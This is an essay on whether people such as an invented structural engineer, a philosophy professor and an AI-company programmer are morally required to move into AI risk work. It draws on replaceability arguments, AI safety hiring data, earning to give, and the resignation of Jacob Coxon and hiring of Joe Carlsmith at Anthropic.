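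A shorter demand can also be harder to refuse, as the example of four years of AI work showed under Scheffler's formula. This is especially likely if AGI arrives within the next decade, which 80,000 Hours thinks may well happen, because Nadia might then do most of her good early. Suppose her first five years would account for 60 of the 80 expected lives and require a sacrifice equal to a twenty-fifth of a life. She could refuse them only if M were at least 1,500. Continuing until retirement would save the other 20 lives and add about a fifth of a life to her sacrifice, so she could refuse to continue if M were at least about 100. With an M of 350, she would therefore be required to work the first five years but not the rest.

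This depends on the danger being concentrated in the next few years. If her work would do equal good in each of 30 years, she would save only about 13 lives in the first five. She would then need an M of about 330 to refuse those five years, almost the same as for a permanent switch.

A temporary duty might not stay temporary. After the five years, someone might tell Nadia that the next five were the decisive ones, and 80,000 Hours has already pushed back the date by which it expects AGI. A series of extensions could take up her whole career. As with Lisa's rescues, the years Nadia had already given should count in her favour each time. She should also find out before she leaves whether an engineering firm would take her back. If it wouldn't, she could lose nearly as much by working on AI risk for five years as by switching permanently.

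## How much one person's switch achieves and what it costs

So far we have treated Nadia's 1 in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe as the difference she would make. But an organisation that advertises a post on AI risk may well fill it whether or not she applies. Suppose 1 in 100 million is the chance that the work in the post would avert a catastrophe if Nadia did it. To find the difference she makes, we have to subtract the chance that the work would avert one without her.

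### The next applicant

The difference you make by taking a job depends partly on whether someone else would do it if you didn't, as is often the case. This is called the problem of replaceability. MacAskill explains it with Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire someone else, who might save nine. In that case, Sophie saves only one more life a week than her replacement would.

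If the next applicant for Nadia's post would do 90% as well as she would, that person would save 72 lives in expectation. Nadia would save 80, so she adds 8. Her own loss is still a quarter of a life, so under Scheffler's formula the multiplier she needs in order to stay falls from 320 to 32.

Many people who would condemn a man for keeping his arms while 80 people died would hesitate to condemn him if the number were eight. Cutting the number to a tenth to account for replaceability does much less to weaken arguments that count 10¹⁶ future lives, because a tenth of 400 million is still 40 million.

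MacAskill ranks careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, and leaves open which, if any, are obligatory. He also finds it plausible that a career can't be obligatory if it requires too great a personal sacrifice. So his argument about replaceability changes the estimate of what Nadia's switch would achieve, but it doesn't establish how much the switch must achieve to be obligatory.

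### The chain of replacements

In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls the comparison with the next applicant the Simple Analysis and argues that it leaves out later effects. The person Nadia displaces will do something else, perhaps displacing another person, and so on down a chain. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect, and his Sophisticated Analysis accounts for each step.

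To see how much difference the chain can make, suppose Nadia takes the post that Omar would have had. Omar finds a similar post, which would otherwise have gone to Priya, who is 90% as good as he is. Priya takes a third post that would otherwise have stood empty. If the three posts are equally important, the gains are:

- 8 lives from Nadia doing Omar's job better than he would have,
- 7.2 lives from Omar doing Priya's job better than she would have,
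- 64.8 lives from Priya doing a job that nobody would have done.

These add up to 80, the figure we started with. If Priya instead gives up on AI and goes back to selling insurance, the total is about 15. The result depends mostly on whether the chain ends with someone filling an empty post, which adds a worker to the field, or with someone leaving, which only replaces a weaker worker with a stronger one.

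A second chain starts at the job Nadia leaves. Her firm will presumably hire another engineer, so the public will still get its bridges. The good her bridges do is therefore a weak reason for her to stay, although her love of designing them is as strong a reason as before.

In the thesis, Todd also defends the stronger claim that the consequences of doing one job instead of another typically determine which career is ethically preferable, even after accounting for moral constraints and the example a person sets. Someone can accept this and still deny that Nadia must choose the preferable career.

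### When nobody else would do the job as well

In its early days, 80,000 Hours relied on the simple comparison, and sometimes suggested that people typically do almost no direct good in a job once we account for who would have replaced them. It withdrew this claim in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where Todd apologised because some people may have been put off valuable jobs. He gave several reasons for the change. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is the employer's first choice and may be much better than the second. The displaced applicant is free to do good elsewhere. And even if someone's true impact is half of what it seems, it may still be large.

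He also warned against using replaceability to excuse harmful work. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Likewise, George could not justify taking the job just because a zealous rival would otherwise take it.

How much Nadia would achieve by switching depends a lot on whether AI safety organisations are short of money or short of people. If they have more good applicants than they can afford to hire, she takes a post that somebody else would have filled. If they have money for posts they can't fill, and she is good enough to fill one, nearly all of her work would otherwise have gone undone.

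*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. It describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that each round regularly brought at least 20 candidates who looked qualified to go further. Yet the paper also reports posts that stayed empty for months, and employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Some candidates with impressive CVs did poorly when given real work to try.

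Employers may also be bad at telling who is best. MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety work under experienced mentors, compared its fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings across five cohorts. It concluded that the applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in those ratings, although the figure for one cohort was 34% (MATS 2026). A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not who did well. An offer would therefore be only modest evidence that Nadia was much better than the person just below her on the list.

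### The size of the field and the competition to enter it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time in AI safety, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%. At those rates, the field would add roughly 280 posts in the following year.

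The analyst guessed these numbers intuitively after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. A reader pointed out that the estimates for past years had all risen since the previous version, and suggested that the current technical figure might be too low by 50% to 100%. The analyst replied that some of the increase came from a change in method. Safety staff at the AI companies are especially hard to count, because many people there work on safety only part of the time. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that all the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

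Even if the true size is twice the estimate, the number of people who want to join is large by comparison. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) also gives figures by subject, though applicants could choose more than one:

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
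| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Pivotal, which runs a similar fellowship, says that it accepts about 3% of applicants and that programmes of this kind accept between 1% and 5%.

People who do get in usually stay. According to MATS, 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. But MATS chose these people from a large pool, so the figure is no guide to how the other applicants fared. That rate may also be harder to repeat as MATS grows. It trained 446 people in its first four years and now runs three programmes a year, which at 120 places each would produce 360 a year. That exceeds the roughly 280 additional posts implied by the growth estimate. Either the field is bigger or growing faster than the estimate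 suggests, or many newly trained people will be competing for the same jobs. Some growth is certainly under way, since MATS itself plans to fill more than 40 full-time posts within a year, according to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*.

### What employers say they lack

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said they were most short of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors, so even organisations with money to spend hire very selectively and prefer people who need little supervision. They also wanted research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. In policy, the main shortage was of people with direct experience of government. MATS interviewed fewer people in policy, and it describes its findings overall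 as impressions, not a quantitative study.

After a year's retraining, Nadia would be a junior AI researcher, and these organisations have plenty of those. She would probably be harder to replace in a job that used what she already knows. The interviewees reported growing demand for people who can manage projects across several organisations and turn technical work into action, and a 35-year-old structural engineer may well have done something like that. She has presumably also had to explain technical risks to clients and officials. But employers may not recognise her experience. Several of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that employers judged them by their familiarity with the AI safety community and could not interpret careers built outside it.

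The 90% figure for how well the next applicant would do is therefore only one possibility. For a junior research post with hundreds of applicants, the next applicant might do 99% as well, and Nadia would then save less than one additional life in expectation. For a post that needs someone with her particular background, the next applicant might be only half as good, and she would save 40 additional lives in expectation.

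### When AI does more of the research

AI models are now doing some of the work that Nadia would be training for. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and draw conclusions from them when someone else has chosen the problem. The study recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on eight open-ended tasks of the kind AI developers face. In its scoring, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computation counts as twice as good.

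Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months from 2023 until then. If the faster pace continued during Nadia's year of retraining, the models would become 16 times as efficient. The 95% range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the improvement over a year could be anywhere from about fivefold to 130-fold.

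An AI model could then fill the post instead of the next applicant. If a model could do 99% of what Nadia would do there, her taking the post would save an extra 0.8 of a life in expectation, and she would be permitted to keep working on bridges if M were just over 3.

But researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a test of this from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced people in the field had compared. They estimate that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. The best model they tried, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better, but designing a good experiment and knowing which experiments would make AI safer seem to be separate abilities, so rapid progress in the first need not bring equal progress in the second.

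This field also has its own reason to keep people involved. If we doubt whether an AI system is safe, people have to check the evidence, because we can't simply rely on that system or closely related ones to judge it. And if models run most of the experiments, one person with good judgement can direct far more research than before, so her contribution might grow.

Nadia may not be that person. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who tend to accept badly designed code. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Nadia has spent her career checking whether structures will stand up, but she would be a beginner at checking software. If human researchers will matter most in the next few years, a year of retraining would also use up much of the time in which she could help. Both points favour policy,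 security or management work that she could start sooner.

### Pay

Nadia's case assumes a pay cut of 30%. How realistic this is depends on the employer, and published trainee pay is only a rough guide to what permanent staff earn. MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, equivalent to $60,000 a year, plus housing, meals and travel. According to Almeida (2026), in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*, Anthropic offered its safety fellows $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, although each fellowship lasts only four months.

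Nadia might take a large pay cut at a non-profit or get a large rise at an AI company. Government jobs generally follow public pay scales, which can't match what the companies offer. Scheffler's formula gives her less protection the more the new job pays, though on Pummer's view she might still be free to refuse it. A 30% cut is a reasonable assumption for a mid-career engineer who joins a charity or a public body, but not for one an AI company wants to hire.

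### Time, strain and family

People who try to switch careers put in many hours before anyone offers them a job. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the applicant yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one application to MATS, including a coding test and a trial task, and did not get a place. Most of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had ever made.

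At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while they had families to support. Three said they could afford to try switching careers but knew others who could not. Multi-day in-person trials are awkward for people who live far away or have other commitments, and could be impossible for a parent of small children. Some parents, though, tried to switch partly because having children made them feel more responsible for the future.

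The evidence on burnout is thin. Seven of the 18 professionals said they had reached a point where they could not keep trying. A reader who commented on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* observed that sending many applications with little chance of success is demoralising because of the rejections. Neither source shows how common burnout is among people who try to enter the field, let alone among those who work in it. Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking.

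### Whether she could go back

A high risk of failure greatly weakens the case for switching only if Nadia can't return to engineering. If she can, failure removes most of the benefit to others, but she also avoids most of the loss.

Suppose again that she would add 8 lives if she found a post and that working there would cost her a quarter of a life. If she finds nothing after a year of retraining and goes back to bridges, say that she has lost a hundredth of a life. If she finds nothing and can't go back, she loses the full quarter for no benefit to anyone. The M she needs in order to refuse the attempt would then be:

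| Chance of finding a post | M needed if she can return | M needed if she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 32 | 32 |
| 1 in 4 | 29 | 8 |
| 1 in 20 | 18 | 1.6 |

With a 1 in 4 chance, for instance, she would save 2 lives in expectation. If she can return, she has a 1 in 4 chance of losing 0.25 of a life and a 3 in 4 chance of losing 0.01, so her expected loss is 0.07 of a life. The expected gain is about 29 times that loss.

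An engineer who switches should find it fairly easy to go back after one year, but much harder after ten, when her professional contacts have moved on and her knowledge of building codes is out of date. She could protect herself by asking for unpaid leave, keeping up any licence she needs, or studying in the evenings first. If she took these steps, the low success rates in AI safety would be a much weaker excuse for not switching than they seem.

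The bored management consultant has little to lose by leaving her job, so her main sacrifice is the time she spends applying. Suppose she spends 300 hours on applications while still employed and has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a post in which she would add 8 lives. The expected benefit is 0.4 of a life. An 80-year life contains about 467,000 waking hours, so even if she gets nothing else from those 300 hours, she gives up about 1/1,600 of a life. She would need an M of over 600 to justify not trying.

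### A duty to find out

Nadia's figures could vary by a factor of 100, depending on which post she applied for and who else wanted it. If M is 100, she is permitted to stay when the next applicant would do 90% as well, since that requires an M of at least 32, but not when the post would otherwise be empty, since that requires 320. She can't tell which situation she is in by reflecting on her love of bridges. This suggests a duty to find out, which is separate from any duty to switch and much easier to meet, since a hundred hours of inquiry would take up about one part in 4,700 of her waking life.

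She could begin by asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggested in 2015. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an analysis posted in October 2025, recommends applying for a few posts before leaving one's current job. It also recommends applying for one of the grants that some funders offer to people changing careers, and keeping the current job if the funder says no. This is sensible, but one refusal shouldn't count for too much. If MATS's applications are a guide, selectors often can't tell who will do well, and MATS says it regularly accepts people who have applied several times before.

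A duty to apply is harder to establish than a duty to find out, because applying does good only if Nadia might accept an offer. If she is permitted to refuse every post she could get, and knows she would, applying would waste her time and the employers'. She can't give that excuse if her permission to stay in her current job depends on facts she hasn't checked.

It would also be a mistake for everyone to apply. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for the same post, 499 of them spend a total of 1,996 hours and get nothing for it. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models this with Alice, an engineer in her mid-thirties who gives away a tenth of her income and is considering taking six months off to look for work in AI safety. How many people like her should try depends on how unequal talent is. Extra applicants soon add almost nothing if the best are only somewhat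 better than the rest, but if a few people achieve vastly more than everyone else, it is worth having many people try in order to find them.

Even in that second situation, people in the model make too many attempts. In one version, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but people deciding for themselves would keep joining until there were over 178,000. They keep joining because each further try costs someone like Alice only about $690, whereas the public also loses the donations she stops making while she has no salary. The numbers are illustrative, and according to the analysis, nobody has measured how talent is distributed. Still, the model supports a limited duty to make a few well-chosen attempts without giving up a salary, and to stop if they go badly.

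### Giving money instead

MacAskill argues that people can typically do more good by earning a high salary in a harmless career, such as engineering, and giving much of it away than by working for a charity. He gives four reasons. A well-paid donor might fund two charity workers, whereas she would have been only one herself. She can choose the best charities, while a job seeker has to take what is on offer. She can move her money if she changes her mind about which problem matters most. And if she doesn't take the well-paid job, whoever does probably won't donate. He multiplies these advantages and guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating. That figure depends on several guesses, including that the donor's chosen charity is ten times as effective as the one she would have worked for.

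Nadia needs much less than that. Suppose she earns $100,000 and would live on $70,000 if she switched. She could instead stay in engineering, live on the same $70,000 and give away $30,000 a year, or $900,000 over 30 years. If it costs $10,000 to save a stranger's life, as in Kagan's example, she would save 90 people and could keep working on bridges. Counting only people alive today, that is slightly more than the 80 lives we first credited to her switch and far more than 8. On these numbers, even Singer's strong principle would require her to stay and give.

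The comparison changes for someone who counts future generations, because saving 90 people from malaria does little to prevent extinction. That person would want Nadia to donate to AI risk work instead. If a worker costs $200,000 a year, her $30,000 would pay for 15% of one. If that worker were 90% as good as Nadia, the donation would be worth about 11 lives on the original scale, still more than the 8 from switching careers.

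But money buys extra work only if organisations can find people to hire. This is easier in a crowded field, where Nadia is also easy to replace. Her donation to AI work is therefore most likely to beat switching in the same conditions that gave us the figure of 8. If the field is short of good people and her post would otherwise stay empty, switching would save 80 lives, while her $30,000 might sit unspent and achieve very little in that field.

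A donor can at least respond to such uncertainty. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends earning to give, taking a well-paid job to donate, as one of two more robust alternatives to working on AI safety directly. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* takes a similar view of people like Alice, unless they have strong evidence of exceptional talent for the new work. If Nadia learned in five years that the risk from AI was smaller than she had thought, she could redirect her donations the same day, whereas an AI safety researcher might have to retrain again.

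80,000 Hours points out that very few people give away 30% of their income. Nadia would have to do it every year for three decades, with nobody to make her continue. If she stays in engineering but spends the $30,000 on herself, she can't justify staying by pointing to the 90 lives her donations could have saved.

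## Changing field of study or employer instead of career

Nadia can't work on AI risk without giving up her work on bridges, but some people can change their subject or employer and keep their profession. A philosopher with a permanent post can start writing about AI next term, and a programmer at an AI company can do similar work for a hospital. These changes often involve less sacrifice than a new career, so a duty to make them is easier to defend. The programmer also has to ask whether her present job makes a catastrophe more likely, because morality may require her to give up more to avoid causing harm than to prevent harm from other sources.

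### A professor who changes subject

Elena, another invented person, is a philosophy professor who studies medieval logic. She has tenure, so her university can't dismiss her for choosing an unfashionable topic. If she turned to philosophical problems about AI, she would keep her salary, her colleagues and her students. But she would give up a subject that she has studied for 20 years and finds fascinating, and in which she has a reputation among its few specialists.

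Suppose this loss comes to a fiftieth of a life, and that Elena would be a tenth as likely as Nadia to avert a catastrophe, so that she would save eight lives in expectation. Under Scheffler's formula, Elena could refuse to change subject only if M were at least 400, whereas Nadia could refuse if M were at least 320. Although Elena would do much less good than Nadia, her excuse for refusing would be slightly weaker because she would give up so much less.

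Scholars without tenure may have more to lose. A doctoral student who changes subject in her third year might lose her supervisor and funding, and a lecturer on a temporary contract needs publications in the area where she hopes to find a permanent job. A first-year undergraduate can switch from chemistry to computer science fairly easily. But she knows least about what she would be good at, and the work that AI safety needs may have changed by the time she graduates.

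### A duty to develop AI for philosophy

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, defend a professional duty concerning AI. They have in mind tools that would find relevant papers, simulate an opponent, map how claims support one another and check arguments for errors. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Philosophers with such tools would discover more truths, so philosophy would progress faster.
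2. AI will probably be good enough for this within a decade.
3. The tools will probably be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them, for instance by checking whether one claim really supports another.
4. Philosophers should put effort into increasing philosophical progress in proportion to how much they can increase it.

They conclude that philosophers have a prima facie obligation, meaning one that other obligations can override, to spend significant effort on developing these tools now and to use them once they exist. To support the fourth step, they argue that philosophical truths spread to other subjects and to public policy. They rely on the principle that we should try to increase value when the net gain would be great, which is weaker than requiring people to always do the most good.

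The obligation falls on philosophers as a community, and some can fulfil it for the rest. Similarly, philosophers have an obligation to investigate ethics, but that doesn't mean every philosopher must become an ethicist. Clay and Ontiveros add that the duty applies only to the extent that someone should be doing philosophy at all. For example, a philosopher who should be taking a partner to hospital has no duty to advance the subject at that moment.

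Clay and Ontiveros's argument is about improving philosophy, not preventing a catastrophe, so it gives Elena no duty to work on AI risk. They also wrote when GPT-4 was new, and their third step has become less convincing since then. AI companies have built general-purpose models that can do much of what is on the list, without waiting for academic philosophers to join in.

Their idea of a duty that a profession holds jointly does apply to AI risk. If philosophers as a group ought to study the problems that advanced AI raises, Elena's duty depends on how many others are already doing so and whether she would add anything. This resembles the fair-share view, but dividing the work is easier within a profession because its members know roughly who works on what.

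### A duty to take part in public debate

The political philosopher Alexandru Volacu comes closer to discussing catastrophe in Justice Everywhere's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers*. He compares academics to the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a lamppost, instead of where he dropped them, because the light is better there. Universities reward articles in good journals, so scholars stay with the narrow topics they already know. Volacu thinks political philosophers would be shirking a moral responsibility if they left AI entirely to others.

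He argues that political philosophers in particular should engage with it because they study how to design institutions and are good at identifying what is objectionable about a practice or policy. Many also have secure, publicly funded posts, so they can speak more independently than officials or companies with an interest in the outcome. They could propose regulations, write for newspapers or work with AI researchers on which values AI systems should follow. He wants them to consider the risk of extinction as well as nearer problems such as discrimination and unemployment.

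Volacu doesn't think every political philosopher should drop their current topic, and he suggests that the duty may bind them collectively rather than individually. Most of what he recommends also requires far less than changing fields. A specialist in voting rights could spend a month learning about AI regulation, respond to a government consultation and then go back to voting rights.

His argument from public funding is the most distinctive, since it doesn't apply to Nadia, whose clients pay her to design bridges. If the public funds scholars partly so that someone will think independently about its problems, it has some claim on their attention when a serious problem arises. It has a weaker claim on Elena, because the university hired her for her knowledge of medieval logic. She also has less to contribute, and a professor who comments confidently on a subject she has barely studied can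 do harm.

### Philosophers who already work on AI

In October 2025, members of a forum for effective altruists discussed how the few philosophers who already take AI risk seriously should spend their time. The discussion began under the post *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that companies were getting surprisingly little from reinforcement learning, a method of improving AI models through trial and error. One reader appreciated the work but thought it a very bad sign that Ord was the person doing it. The reader argued that many people can analyse data about AI progress, but hardly anyone has both philosophical training and a serious interest in AI risk, so those few should work on the philosophical problems.

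The reader was appealing to comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work they are best at relative to others, even if they are also good at something else. On this view, a philosopher who stays in the field and at the university can still make a mistake by working on AI risk in the wrong way.

Another reader replied that nobody else had done Ord's analysis, although equity researchers and journalists had every reason to. This puzzled Ord too. He said he divided his research time roughly equally between AI progress and more philosophical work. He suspected the philosophical work was generally more important, but it was harder to tell whether it was on the right track, and fewer people wanted it. He also said he was vastly more effective when he could see how to approach a problem and felt driven to write up the results.

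A philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time doubted that solving the philosophical problems was feasible. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics but convinced few of his colleagues. AI researchers also show little interest in such work. The first reader answered that if the problems are that hard, we should slow AI development until we can solve them. He or she later suggested that philosophers might start by making the problems clearer to researchers and the public.

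The exchange suggests that people with scarce training have good reason to use it, but only if the problems that need it can be solved in time and somebody will act on the answers. Ord estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety. With so few, one more might help others understand the problems much more clearly, even if none of them solves a problem that Parfit could not.

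### Free inquiry and curiosity

A duty to study AI would threaten academic freedom if universities enforced it. If a university ordered Elena to abandon medieval logic, it would be doing what tenure is meant to prevent. But she could conclude for herself that she ought to change subject without anyone interfering with her freedom. Freedom of inquiry gives her a right to choose her own topic, though a choice she has a right to make can still be morally wrong.

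A better argument is that nobody can reliably predict which research will be useful. In 1936 Alan Turing published a paper on a problem in mathematical logic, and the imaginary machine he described became a model for the modern computer. A committee looking for useful research might well have told him to work on something else. If every scholar moved to the problem that looked most urgent, we would lose discoveries like his and have fewer experts to turn to if the next emergency had nothing to do with AI.

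This is a good reason for some people to keep studying medieval logic, but a weaker reason for Elena to be one of them. Most obscure research never turns out to matter much, and the research that does may take decades, which is longer than people who expect transformative AI within ten years think we have. But the argument shows that the duty can't fall on everybody, and nobody has worked out who should be exempt.

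Curiosity also affects how good the work is. Ord's remark about his own drive fits what many scholars find. A professor who studies AI only out of guilt may write papers that add nothing, and the number of lives Elena could expect to save would then fall from eight towards zero. But she can't know in advance that AI would bore her. It raises questions that interest logicians, such as what follows from a set of instructions and when an argument is valid. She could teach one course on the subject before deciding, and if it didn't interest her, she would have a much better reason to return to her manuscripts than she has now.

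Curiosity can matter morally even when it benefits nobody else. On Pummer's view, Elena's love of medieval logic helps give her permission to choose it. But her two subjects differ less than music and medicine do, since she would teach and write philosophy either way. Her permission should therefore be weaker than Nadia's, though still much stronger than one based on the colour of someone's glasses.

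### Helping people and not harming them

Marcus, also invented, is an engineer who makes an AI company's models more capable. Suppose his work adds 1 in 100 million to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, adding 80 expected deaths, and he would lose the equivalent of a quarter of a life by quitting. The numbers are the same as Nadia's, but many people would judge him more harshly for staying. They think we must accept larger losses to avoid harming people than to help them, which is why a dying driver may not run over a pedestrian to reach hospital in time.

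The no-harm version of Scheffler's prerogative supports this judgement, since it could excuse Nadia but not Marcus. Consequentialists, however, think that if 80 lives are enough to require Marcus to quit, they are enough to require Nadia to switch.

In real life, Marcus would probably lose less than a quarter of a life by quitting. In Cholbi's terms, he would change jobs but could keep his career, since many organisations need good programmers. He might give up a lot of money, but he could still do the kind of work he loves.

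Whether Marcus harms anyone is less clear. His managers decide what to build, hundreds of colleagues help build it, and an AI system would do the damage. He is in some ways like a chemist at a plant that may explode but that the owners keep running to stay ahead of a rival. If the chemist's job is to make the plant run faster, she can't say that its safety is entirely the owners' business. She seems less responsible than someone who sets off an explosion, but more responsible than a passer-by who does nothing to prevent one.

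It also can't always be wrong to impose a risk on others, because then nobody could drive. Suppose a careful driver has a 1 in 1,000 lifetime chance of killing somebody else. Most of us accept this risk because it is small, we impose similar risks on one another, and elected governments make the rules of the road. Marcus adds 80,000 times as many expected deaths as the driver, and most of the people he puts at risk don't build AI systems and have had little say in the matter.

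All this assumes that his work increases the risk. Marcus might think that his company is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer with it in the lead. If he is right, the objection that he contributes to harm fails, and he might even have a reason to work harder.

### Advice about harmful jobs

In guidance for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Todd consider taking a harmful job in order to do more good, for example by donating the salary. If the work does serious harm, they advise against it in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger. They give weight to the view that it is wrong to harm some people to help others more, because that view could be right. They also warn that calculations in favour of doing harm often leave out some of its bad effects.

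This guidance allows exceptions, so Marcus can't tell from it exactly when to quit. 80,000 Hours has treated jobs at leading AI companies as a difficult case, saying they might be the best option for some people and very harmful for others.

Someone who guards a company's models against theft is in a different position from someone who makes the models more powerful, but the line between safety work and work that increases the danger isn't always clear. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, note that the techniques researchers use to align AI systems have arguably been crucial in making them reliable enough to sell. If so, some safety work also helps to finance the next, more dangerous model, and a person can't tell from a job's title alone whether the work does harm.

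### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff did understand, in his view, but had convinced themselves that they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under,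 though, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Some of his colleagues agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed,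 and published a plan to continue.

These replies show that people can agree the danger is grave and still disagree about whether to keep working. Coxon and Hubinger seem to differ mainly over what an individual should do when the companies won't stop. The replies are striking admissions, but they don't establish that the risk is above 10%, because Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI and experts elsewhere disagree widely.

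Coxon lost money by resigning. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. Nolan reports that the company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon cited the loss to answer the suspicion that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, since he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

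If Coxon's work was making a catastrophe more likely, keeping his unvested shares would be a poor excuse for continuing it, because the duty to avoid harm can require people to give up far more. If he was wrong about the danger, or about whether his company made it worse, he gave up a fortune without needing to. He would still have acted with integrity in Williams's sense, because he refused to do work he believed was wrong.

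### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Ten months earlier, Joe Carlsmith had moved in the opposite direction. He had worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and had spent much of that time on risks from AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the written specification of how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave.

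Some people doubt that this work matters much for preventing a catastrophe, because they think a rule against taking over the world is easy to write and the hard part is getting an AI system to obey it. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight, but he thinks even an obedient system could cause a disaster if its instructions were badly chosen. He also expects the content of the instructions to affect how well a model follows them, and to matter for other dangers such as misuse by people seeking power. He thought he was especially well placed to contribute, and that he would learn a lot by seeing up close what he had been writing about.

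He took the job while holding views about the industry nearly as grim as Coxon's. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important role in that. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them try. He also denies that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, partly because delaying it by a few years could make it safer.

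On a first pass, he still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A leading AI company can set standards for the rest of the industry, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he admits that this comparison could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist. He also says he is less sure of his view than he would like to be.

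Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on being right about this. He says that someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually strengthen it, but that a particular person's work there can still do good. He accepts that good results might not be enough to make joining permissible, and he doesn't try to settle the question in general. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including companies he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to do harm overall.

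That intuition is plausible for some roles. A safety inspector who joins a dangerous factory to make it safer does not act wrongly just because the factory should be closed. But her position would be worse if the owners used her presence to keep the factory open. Carlsmith recognises this danger. He worries that his move will signal more confidence in Anthropic than he has, and says he wrote the essay partly to prevent that.

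He also worries that a company job could distort what he says or thinks. He arranged to need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to keep talking to people with different views. A salary and shares might bias him too, so he intended to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. One reader reasonably asked why he would accept shares at all, since his job might require him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. Declining them would remove a large incentive to find the company's products safe, and he would still have his salary.

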